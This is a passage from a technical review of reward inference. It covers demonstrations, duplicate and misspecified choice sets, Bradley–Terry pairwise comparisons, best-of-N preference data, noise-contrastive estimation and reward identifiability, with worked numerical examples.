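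Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable control problems give the reference a physical meaning. Each problem specifies passive dynamics, p(x′|x), the probability that a system in state x moves to state x′ if nobody makes any effort. A controller can replace these probabilities with others, u(x′|x), but pays KL(u‖p) for doing so, in addition to a cost for spending time in bad states. The best control is:

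u(x′|x) = p(x′|x) · z(x′) / Σ p(y|x) · z(y)

The sum runs over every possible next state y. The desirability of x′ is z(x′) = exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected future cost from x′. The problems are called linearly solvable because z satisfies a linear equation, z(x) = exp(−cost(x)) · Σ p(x′|x)·z(x′), which a computer can solve much more easily than the usual equations of optimal control.

An observer who knows the passive dynamics can work backwards from behaviour to desirability. Suppose the current would carry an unsteered boat to the left bank 80% of the time and to the right bank 20% of the time, but crews land on each bank equally often. Dividing the observed shares by the passive ones and taking logs gives −0.47 for the left bank and 0.92 for the right, so the right bank is more desirable by 1.39. Judged by their landings alone, the crews would have seemed indifferent. An engineer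 can measure a boat's passive dynamics by turning off the engine. Most human behaviour, such as a taxi driver's choice of route, can't be observed without the person's preferences, so the observer has to assume what habit and circumstance alone would produce.

### Duplicate options

A uniform reference over options depends on how the analyst lists them. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser, which follows the exponential rule with equal reference weight on every listed option, has two equally rewarding routes, north and south. It goes north half the time. If the analyst lists nine more equally rewarding versions of the northern route, each differing by one side street, ten of the eleven options go north. The chooser then goes north 10 times in 11, although the northern route is no more rewarding than before.

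The inference goes wrong in the opposite direction. If real people still split evenly between north and south, each northern variant gets 5% of the trips and the southern route gets 50%. The analyst will conclude that the southern route's reward is 2.30 (the natural logarithm of ten) higher than that of any northern one. Economists have discussed this problem with duplicates since at least 1960. It is worse for movement than for shopping, because there are infinitely many slightly different ways to walk around a table or move an arm.

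Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for it by dividing each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

R(ξ) is the reward of trajectory ξ, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar its features are to those of ξ′. The sum (an integral in a continuous space) is over all trajectories ξ′. In the example, the sum is about ten for each northern variant and one for the southern route, so each direction again has a probability of one half. In the forward rule, the correction replaces the uniform reference with one proportional to 1/Σs.

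To test whether people behave this way, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 online participants to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same left route but three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, and the corrected model predicted no change. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected one. But the second group had only 37 usable participants, so the extra routes may still have drawn some people to the right, though fewer than the Boltzmann model predicts.

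The correction needs a bandwidth, which sets how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options. If the bandwidth is very wide, every trajectory resembles every other, and if it is very narrow, each resembles only itself. In both cases the similarity sums are equal for all trajectories, so the model reduces to the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth automatically from the density of sampled trajectories. This is convenient, but a bandwidth based on density in feature space may not match what people regard as the same route.

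If a demonstration has many close neighbours, the Boltzmann model learns too little from it, because all the neighbours count as good alternatives that the person passed over. If it has few neighbours, the model learns too much. Bobu and colleagues examined this with twelve people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An arm has too many possible movements to list, so they compared each demonstration with a random sample of them and repeated the inference with ten different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but not with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attribute this to the few demonstrations in sparse regions, which dominate the Boltzmann inference whichever sample it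 uses. The true rewards were unknown, so the experiment measured the models' consistency but not their accuracy.

### Options the person did not have

An analyst can also list options that the person never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who notices only one packet of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The options a person could actually have chosen are called the choice set. Assuming a choice set amounts to assuming a reference that is uniform inside the set and zero outside it.

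Freedman and colleagues had a robot learn how much a simulated person valued avoiding lava and finishing quickly in grid environments. The person picked the best demonstration from one choice set, but the robot interpreted it as a choice from another. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. Median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so most errors did no harm. Mean regret was 0.23 when the robot's set contained everything in the person's set plus a better option. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when each set contained options missing from the other and the best option was only in the robot's set.

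In one case of this last type, the person had only long routes through lava and chose the least bad one. The robot's set included that route and several shorter ones that crossed less lava, but not the worse route the person had rejected. The demonstrated route was therefore the worst in the robot's set. The robot inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible, when the person wanted the opposite.

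Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set. This makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely, since a large set will probably include the options the person rejected. It does not help in the peanut example, where the robot assumed too large a set. A larger set may also contain more near-duplicates, which would make the counting problem worse unless the designer corrects for similarity.

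### Evidence from the state of the world

Sometimes there are no demonstrations, and the only evidence of people's behaviour is the state of their surroundings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have already arranged their environment to suit them. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, extends maximum-entropy methods to this kind of evidence. AIhub describes a robot whose owner asks it to go to a purple door. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the door, it will knock over a vase on the shortest path. But if people have been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still standing, they have probably been avoiding it.

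The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase would be to survive if the person didn't care about it. Suppose an indifferent person has a 50% chance of breaking the vase each day, and a careful person never breaks it. The vase would survive ten days with an indifferent person about one time in a thousand, so finding it intact favours care by roughly 1,000 to 1. After one day the ratio is only 2 to 1. If the vase is on a high shelf that nobody passes, both kinds of person leave it intact, so its survival is not evidence of care.

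Freedman and colleagues describe this inference as a choice among all the states that a person could have reached in T time steps. To calculate it, an analyst has to assume a starting state (or a probability for each possible one), the number of steps, and how the world changes. The starting state matters less for the intact vase, because a vase that is intact now must have been intact at the start. If a vase is broken now but was certainly intact ten days ago, a careful person could not have left it that way. If there was a 20% chance that it was already broken, the evidence favours indifference by only about 5 to 1.

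The inference from a house of cards depends even more on the starting state. If the period began with a loose deck, we can infer that somebody worked to build the house, but if the house was already there, we can infer only that nobody has knocked it down since. Shah and colleagues report that their algorithm could infer side effects to avoid and preferences about how a space should be organised. They tested it in small environments designed to demonstrate the idea, with much simpler dynamics than a real home.

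### A direct test of the reference policy

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the reference while keeping the demonstrations the same. The method learns how the expert's log-probability of an action changes as the action changes slightly, then subtracts the corresponding change under a reference policy. The difference is proportional to the change in the action's long-term value, which the method uses to calculate the reward. A uniform reference policy gives every action the same log-probability, so the subtracted change is zero.

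The experiments compared a uniform reference with a Gaussian one, a bell curve over actions whose centre and width depend on the situation. The Gaussian came from a neural network that was not fitted to the demonstrations and was frozen before the inference began. In each of the three tasks, a simulated body had to learn to move. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return, which is the total true reward in an episode.

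| Task | Uniform reference | Gaussian reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 284.56 ± 27.64 | 208.42 ± 7.25 | 315.55 ± 1.38 |
| Walker2d | 4933.41 ± 52.79 | 4722.40 ± 230.42 | 5861.18 ± 73.99 |
| Hopper | 3413.50 ± 210.23 | 3868.04 ± 79.58 | 4098.17 ± 247.70 |

The uniform reference reached 90% of the expert's return on Swimmer, compared with 66% for the Gaussian. The Gaussian did better on Hopper, with 94% compared with 83%. The uniform reference was slightly ahead on Walker2d, with 84% compared with 81%, but this gap was a little smaller than the standard deviation of the Gaussian version's returns.

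The Hopper result is surprising because the experts were trained with soft actor-critic, which rewards high entropy and so has a uniform reference built in. If only the reference mattered, the uniform version should have done at least as well on every task. But Chen and colleagues also estimated values from actions sampled from the reference policy, so changing it altered the training data as well as the interpretation of the expert. The test shows that the choice of reference can greatly affect performance, but not how much of that effect comes from attributing the wrong part of the behaviour to reward.

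Return is also an indirect measure of whether a reward is correct, because two different rewards can lead to equally good behaviour. For example, potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which behaviour is best. Chen and colleagues specified both references in advance rather than inferring them. They state that, without further assumptions, demonstrations are not enough in general to separate an unknown reference policy from the reward.

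## Rewards inferred from pairwise comparisons

To infer a reward from demonstrations, an analyst has to assume what a person without preferences would have done. In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks one of two responses, so the records show how often each response lost as well as how often it won. This makes the assumption unnecessary if the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the inferred reward depends on which pairs the judge saw. In some datasets, no judge compared the chosen response with the rejected one, so the rejected responses become the reference.

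### Why comparisons seem to need no reference

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) credits the Bradley-Terry model first to Zermelo (1929) and then to Bradley and Terry (1952). In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on the other items on offer. For pairs, the model implies that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A should beat C at 9 to 2, or 82% of the time.

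To fit the model, a researcher looks for the scores that make the total loss as small as possible. For each record, the Bradley–Terry loss is:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.29 when the chosen response scores 1.10 higher and rises to 1.39 when it scores 1.10 lower. If A wins 75 of its 100 comparisons with B, raising A's score reduces the loss on those 75 comparisons and increases it on the other 25. The two effects balance when the model predicts that A wins 75% of the time, which happens when A scores log 3, or 1.10, higher than B.

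The balance point would be the same if A had won 7,500 comparisons out of 10,000. The probability of a record is the probability that the pair appears, multiplied by the probability that the judge then picks the recorded winner. Only the second factor depends on the scores. After taking logs, the first is an added constant, so it doesn't affect which scores fit best. In the canteen, by contrast, a dish's share of the meals depended on both the diners' tastes and the number of trays on the counter.

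Pairs that the judge never sees can also get a score gap. Suppose A wins 675 of 900 comparisons with B, B wins 60 of 100 with C, and nobody compares A with C. The gaps are 1.10 and 0.41, which puts A ahead of C by 1.50. The standard error is 0.08 for the gap between A and B, 0.20 for B and C, and 0.22 for A and C, so most of the uncertainty about A and C comes from the smaller set of comparisons. Swapping the two sample sizes while keeping the win rates the same would change the precision of the scores but not their values.

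Han and colleagues describe this dependence by treating the items as points in an electrical network and each comparison as a wire. Their bound on the error in the estimated gap between two items has one term that grows with the square root of the resistance between them and another that depends on how well connected the whole network is.

The comparisons must connect all the items in a single network. If the items fall into two groups and no judge compares across them, adding 5 to every score in one group changes no prediction about any pair in the data. Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of items, the fitted scores approach the true ones if the network is connected and the number of comparisons on every link grows without limit. A finite dataset must meet a stricter condition. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique set of finite scores exists only if a chain of wins leads from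 every item to every other. If item A never loses a comparison, raising its score always lowers the training loss, so no finite score is best for it.

Han and colleagues extend the guarantee to a growing number of items, n, when the true scores stay bounded. If each pair is selected independently at random, the smallest selection probability only has to exceed (log n)²/n by a factor that grows with n. The other probabilities can vary freely above that minimum. A dataset could therefore include some pairs thousands of times more often than others without biasing the estimated scores, provided the judgements follow the model.

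### When the judgements do not follow the model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and begin with the records themselves. For a given prompt and pair of responses, let ω be the share of the pair's appearances in which the first response is the chosen one. They prove that the average Bradley–Terry loss can be written as:

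average loss = C + s · average of KL(ω ‖ model's prediction)

C does not depend on the scores, and s is the share of records whose two responses differ. The KL divergence is between two Bernoulli distributions, one with success probability ω and the other with the model's predicted probability. The average is over the comparison distribution, which gives how often each pair appears, regardless of which response wins.

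If some set of scores matches ω for every pair, all the divergences are zero and the weights make no difference. This is the large-sample version of the favourable case in the previous section. If no set of scores can do this, the fitted scores come closest to the true preferences on the pairs that appear most often. Statisticians call this fit a KL projection onto the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle. The table shows the best-fitting scores both when the three pairs appear equally often and when one pair makes up 10% of the comparisons and the other two make up 45% each.

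| Pair shown only 10% of the time | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| A and B | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

The judge's preferences are the same in every row, but each response ranks first in one row. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time. Collecting more data in the same proportions would make these scores more precise without correcting them.

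Circular preferences are an extreme case, but there is reason to doubt that judgements of text fit the model exactly. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences between texts violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third option changed which of the original two a trained policy favoured.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result with artificial preferences. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 records, the scores learned from the altered preferences were at least as close to the best-fitting scores as those learned from the originals, with a typical error of 0.07 compared with 0.10. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8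 for the originals. Scores can therefore converge as the data grow while the predicted probabilities remain wrong.

The analyst can choose the weights deliberately instead of letting the data collection determine them. The method in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the log-odds for every pair and finds the Bradley–Terry scores closest to them, with equal weight on each pair. These scores have a clear definition even if the model is wrong, and in the circular example they are all zero. However, the method needs an estimate for every pair, which is impractical when the items are free-form texts. Equal weighting also makes the scores depend on which items the analyst lists. Ten near-copies of one response would have ten times the influence of a single copy, much as near-duplicate routes distorted the rewards inferred from demonstrations.

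### Rejected responses as the reference

In some datasets, no judge has seen the two responses together. A developer can take the chosen responses from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weaker model, or use different instructions to produce good and bad answers. Each record then pairs a response from one source with a response drawn independently from the other.

Let p₊(y) be the probability that the first source produces response y, and p₋(y) the probability for the second. Among records that contain both y and y′, the odds that y is the chosen one are:

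p₊(y) · p₋(y′) / ( p₊(y′) · p₋(y) )

This is the ratio p₊/p₋ for y divided by the same ratio for y′, so the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with scores:

r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ) + constant

The formula is the inversion formula from the canteen at a temperature of 1, with the rejected responses as the reference distribution. (It also resembles the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, a method of training language models.)

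Suppose 60% of the chosen responses are long and 40% are short, and we treat all long responses as one response and all short ones as another. If 30% of the rejected responses are long, the reward is log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, for long responses and −0.56 for short ones. If the rejected responses instead come from a weaker model that writes long responses 80% of the time, the rewards become −0.29 and 0.69. The reward now favours short responses, even though the chosen responses are the same. It measures how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, which may have little to do with what users like.

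Pukdee and colleagues also prove the converse, that if a set of preferences follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores r, one can construct a dataset with independent draws that has the same preferences. The construction draws rejected responses from any distribution μ that covers all the responses, and chosen responses from a distribution proportional to μ(y)·exp(r(y)). This is the forward rule with μ as the reference. Any such μ works because it cancels in the ratio p₊/p₋.

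The converse guarantees only that such a dataset exists. Real data can follow the Bradley–Terry model even when the chosen and rejected responses are not drawn independently. Suppose a judge compares A with B repeatedly and picks A 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so the fitted reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A makes up 75% of the chosen responses and 25% of the rejected ones, so applying the log-ratio formula to these two sets gives a gap of 2.20. That gap would be correct if the chosen and rejected responses had been paired at random. A would then be chosen over B in 56.25% of the pairs and B over A in 6.25%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the remaining pairs would match a response with itself.

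Whether the rejected responses act as a reference depends on how the developer made the pairs. If a judge saw both responses and chose between them according to the model, the source of the responses cancels out of the score. If the chosen and rejected responses were produced separately, the labels indicate which source each response came from, and the score depends partly on the rejected source.

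### Learning by comparison with noise

Statisticians have used the same log ratio on purpose. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced a way to estimate a probability distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. With equal amounts of each, the best possible classifier gives item u this probability of being real:

p_data(u) / ( p_data(u) + p_noise(u) )

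If an item is three times as common in the data as in the noise, the classifier assigns a 75% probability that it came from the data. The classifier's log-odds are log(p_data/p_noise), which is the score for independently drawn responses with the noise replacing the rejected responses.

The method was designed for models whose normalising constant is impractical to compute. Since the classifier processes items one at a time, it can learn this constant along with the model's other parameters. The Bradley–Terry loss can't be used to learn the constant because it depends only on differences between scores, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

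Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, describe the noise as a reference distribution and give conditions for choosing it. The noise must have nonzero probability wherever the data do. For example, if the noise contains only negative numbers, the classifier cannot learn the distribution of data that are all positive. The noise should also resemble the data in some respects, because a classifier can separate very different samples without learning much about the structure of either. Preference data made from independent draws have the same weaknesses. A kind of response that appears only among the chosen ones has no finite score, and if the rejected responses are all gibberish, a reward model can identify the chosen ones just by learning to recognise gibberish.

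Noise-contrastive estimation and reward learning use the ratio differently. In noise-contrastive estimation, the analyst knows the noise distribution and adds its logarithm back to recover the distribution of the data. The choice of noise therefore affects the accuracy of the estimate but not its target, and Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that even the effect on accuracy disappears as the amount of noise grows. For an already normalised model, with noise distributed like the data, the variance is twice the theoretical minimum when there is as much noise as data, and 1.1 times the minimum when there is ten times as much. A developer who uses the log ratio as a reward adds nothing back. Collecting more rejected responses makes the estimated ratio more accurate, but the reward still depends on the source of those responses.

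### A perfect judge and two pools

In ordinary preference data, the chosen and rejected responses often come from the same language model. A developer samples N responses to each prompt, and a judge picks the best. The rejected response is either chosen at random from the others or the worst of them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, begin with a simpler case, in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the same model. They assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that no responses tie.

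Let p be the probability that the model produces a particular response. Let F be the probability that it produces this response or a worse one, and F⁻ the probability that it produces a worse one. The response is the best of N draws if every draw is this response or worse, but they are not all worse. The probability of this is F^N − (F⁻)^N, so the fitted score, apart from a constant, is:

r = log( (F^N − (F⁻)^N) / p )

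With N = 2, the numerator is (F − F⁻)·(F + F⁻). Since F − F⁻ equals p, the score simplifies to log(F + F⁻).

Four responses might be equally likely in one pool but have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, from worst to best, in another.

| Response | Base share, even pool | Chosen share | Score | Base share, uneven pool | Chosen share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −1.39 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
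| Third | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.29 | 0.40 | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Best | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Both pools give the right order, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this holds for any pool and any N, but the gaps between rewards differ. In the even pool, the gap between the best and worst responses is 1.95, so the predicted odds that the best beats the worst are 7 to 1. In the uneven pool, the gap is 2.94 and the odds are 19 to 1. The gap between the best and second-best responses is 0.34 in the even pool and 0.31 in the uneven pool.

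The judge would pick the best response every time, so neither set of odds describes the judge. The judge appears uncertain because they never see the rejected response. In the even pool, the rejected response is better than the chosen one in 29% of the records that contain two different responses.

The formula's scores also don't depend on how much better one response is than another, because the judge reports only the order. The distances between scores depend only on the pool and N. With N = 8, the gap between best and worst in the even pool grows from 1.95 to 10.98, although the judge and the responses are the same. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to rank responses, but it does matter to one who averages rewards over many prompts or trades them off against a KL penalty.

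### Margin and connectivity

The calculations so far are for unlimited data. With a limited number of records, the estimated scores contain errors. An error changes the order of two responses only if it is larger than the margin, the gap between their true scores, so a larger margin makes the order easier to learn.

The size of the errors depends on connectivity. For any two candidate score functions, we divide how much their predicted gaps differ on the training pairs by how much they differ on the test cases. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is low, two score functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test cases. For a plain list of items, connectivity corresponds to the measure of overall connection in Han and colleagues' bound.

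In best-of-N data, raising N increases the margins and reduces connectivity. The margin between two responses grows roughly in proportion to N, at a rate that depends on how much of the pool lies between them. The comparisons also concentrate on the best response, which in the even pool above is chosen 44% of the time when N is 2 and 90% when N is 8. Comparisons between the two worst responses fall from one in 12 to one in 768. A reward model trained on data with a large N would learn a lot about what beats a mediocre response but very little about whether a mediocre response is better than a terrible one.

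Pukdee and colleagues tested both factors on artificial data with 16 items and a known score function. Increasing the smallest margins without changing the order improved accuracy, especially with few records. In a second experiment, they kept the true scores fixed and varied the rejected responses from very bad to very good. Connectivity was low at both extremes. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high, as expected of a worst-case measure. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

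They also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public preference dataset. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, using labels from a separate reward model.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
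| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasise safety, as one would expect if its better connectivity made up for the small margins. UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. However, there are only four datasets, and they also differ in their prompts, responses and judges. PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite its smaller margins and lower connectivity, but the difference of 0.8 percentage points is only about 1.2 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

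The best-of-N paper tested how the choice of N affects accuracy. On artificial data with independent rejected responses, a larger N gave better accuracy when records were scarce. With 8,192 or more records, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger value, and with 131,072 records it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with real language-model responses and a reward model as the judge, Pukdee and colleagues found that large N again did better in small samples, but with more data small N matched it without surpassing it. They suggest that connectivity may matter less there because the test does not cover all responses evenly.

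N = 2 with 8,192 records matched the accuracy of N = 16 with 2,048 records, and needed half as many generated responses (16,384 instead of 32,768). Using a smaller N with more records can therefore be useful when judgements are cheap. If human judgements are the main expense, a larger N is the better choice.

A developer can also change the pool. The margin between two responses grows with the share of the pool that falls between them, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend adding responses that fall between those the reward model most needs to distinguish. For safety, these are mediocre responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones. In their experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. Adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which they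 attribute to the original pool already being strong.

The result for general-purpose prompts is harder to interpret. The recommendation was to spread the pool across middling and good responses, yet removing responses from parts of that range improved accuracy and adding them reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues take this as evidence that concentration is harmful. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the most and least accurate pools had quite similar score distributions.

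### When the judge compares the two responses

The log-ratio formula does not apply exactly to the usual best-of-N procedures, because the chosen and rejected responses come from the same set of N candidates. If the judge never errs, the chosen response is always better than the rejected one, so the same response wins every time a given pair appears in the data.

No finite scores can match a win rate of 100%. Doubling every gap between scores reduces the loss, so the scores grow forever unless something limits them. Ford's condition rules out this situation, in which no chain of wins leads back from the worst response to the best. One example is the standard case of N = 2, where the judge compares two responses and the loser becomes the rejected one. The data then determine the order of the responses, but the distances between their scores depend on whatever limits the scores, such as the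 form of the reward model or the decision to stop training.

For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues show that the difference from the independent version shrinks as N grows. When the rejected response is a random one of the other candidates, their bound on the squared difference in score gaps falls in proportion to 1/(N − 1). When it is the worst candidate, the bound falls exponentially, and the scores approach those obtained by drawing the chosen and rejected responses from separate sets of N. These bounds provide little information about the difference at N = 2.

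Real judges make mistakes and change their minds, which usually keeps the scores finite. If a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, the score gap of 1.10 reflects the judge's inconsistency and no longer depends on the pool. The gap measures how reliably the judge can tell the two responses apart, which may differ from how much better one is. A judge might always prefer an answer with one fewer typo, but hesitate between two long answers when one contains a serious error.

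Some datasets link the two responses even more closely, as when a writer produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues regard this as a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data, although linked responses can still follow the model, as with the judge who compared A and B repeatedly. Another weakness of edited pairs is that each response appears mainly alongside its own revision, so the responses may fall into many small groups with few comparisons between them. A reward model can then compare responses from different groups only through features they share, such as length or tone.

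## What the data leave undetermined

More data make an inferred reward more precise, but even unlimited data would leave some features of it undetermined. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, given the model's assumptions. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) defines identifiability relative to the differences an analyst is willing to ignore. The reward is identifiable up to those differences if any two rewards that predict the same behaviour differ only in those ways. Most analysts ignore a constant added to the reward, but other differences can change what a robot or language model does with it.

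### Constants, scales and shaping

Adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change how well the rewards fit pairwise comparisons, because judges only compare responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + c(x) fits equally well for any function c. So if two answers to a cooking question score 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question score 5 and 4, the legal answers are not necessarily better.

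As in the canteen example, the data also leave the scale of r undetermined unless the analyst knows the temperature T, because multiplying r and T by the same positive number changes no choice probability. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by setting T to 1.

Behaviour that unfolds over several steps allows a less obvious change, potential shaping. An analyst picks any function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number. When action a takes a person from state s to state s′, the new reward is:

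r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount rate γ is a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. Entering a state adds its discounted potential, and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount. Over a long trajectory these terms cancel, leaving only −Φ at the starting state, which the person's actions don't affect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may alter which policies are optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

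### What each kind of data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward would leave each kind of data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data, a known temperature, and people who follow the assumed choice rule exactly.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
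| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational person | Shaping with any potential; how the reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes; rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
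| Demonstrations by an optimal person | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |

Clips are the most informative because they can start and end in different states, so shaping adds a different amount to each clip and would change the judge's answers. Shaping adds the same amount to all complete trajectories with the same starting state, and that amount cancels when the judge compares them.

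Every kind of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from, but other uses need more informative data. For instance, demonstrations by an optimal person are not enough to predict how often a noisily rational person with the same reward would make each mistake.

The table omits comparisons by a judge who never errs, which can be insufficient even for finding an optimal policy. Suppose such a judge prefers arriving early to arriving on time, and arriving on time to arriving late. Rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 2, 0.5 and 0. If one route always arrives on time and another is equally likely to arrive early or late, the reliable route is better under the first set of rewards and the gamble is better under the second. A noisy judge would reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards by making more mistakes when the rewards are close.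 Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring the gaps this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

### When the environment changes

Suppose a walker leaves home by the left road to a park or the right road to a market. The walk ends one step later. The discount rate is 0.9 and the temperature is 1.

Reward P gives 1 for visiting the park and 0 for everything else. The left road leads to the park in one step, so taking it is worth 0.9, and the walker does so 71% of the time. Reward L gives 0.9 for taking the left road and nothing for visiting the park, so the walker still goes left 71% of the time. Shaping turns P into L if the potential is 1 in the park and 0 elsewhere. The council then reroutes the roads so that the left one leads to the market and the right one to the park.

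| Situation | Share going left under P | Share going left under L |
|---|---|---|
| Original roads | 71% | 71% |
| Destinations swapped | 29% | 71% |
| Original roads, discount rate of 0.5 | 62% | 71% |

The swap creates a problem because L assigns the 0.9 to taking the left road, whereas the shaping formula assigns it to arriving at the park by either road. The two were indistinguishable as long as the left road always led to the park.

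Watching the walker under both layouts shows whether the walker prefers the left road, the park, or both. Let b be the reward for taking the left road minus the reward for taking the right, and let d be the reward for the park minus the reward for the market. The log-odds of going left are b + 0.9d before the swap and b − 0.9d after it. If the share going left drops from 71% to 29%, then b is 0 and d is 1. If it stays at 71%, b is 0.9 and d is 0. If it drops to 50%, b is 0.45 and d is 0.5, so the walker prefers both the left road and the park.

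Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits one person's behaviour. They assume that the person maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy methods:

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, π(a|s) is the observed probability of that action, λ is the temperature, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′. The function v gives the total future value of each state, and the analyst can choose any v. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown values. The observed probabilities in each state must add up to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent values and leave one free number per state.

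A second set of demonstrations, with the same reward but a different discount rate or different transitions, gives more equations. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets determine the reward up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing", which usually requires actions to have sufficiently varied effects on where the person ends up. The walker's two layouts don't meet this condition because every walk ends at the park or the market, so adding 5 to the reward of both wouldn't change any choices.

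Meeting the condition only narrowly helps little with real data. If the walker's discount rate changed from 0.9 to 0.89, the share going left under P would fall by 0.2 percentage points. An analyst would need about 760,000 walks at each rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Choosing the environments well can make the task much easier. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can observe the person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments the algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

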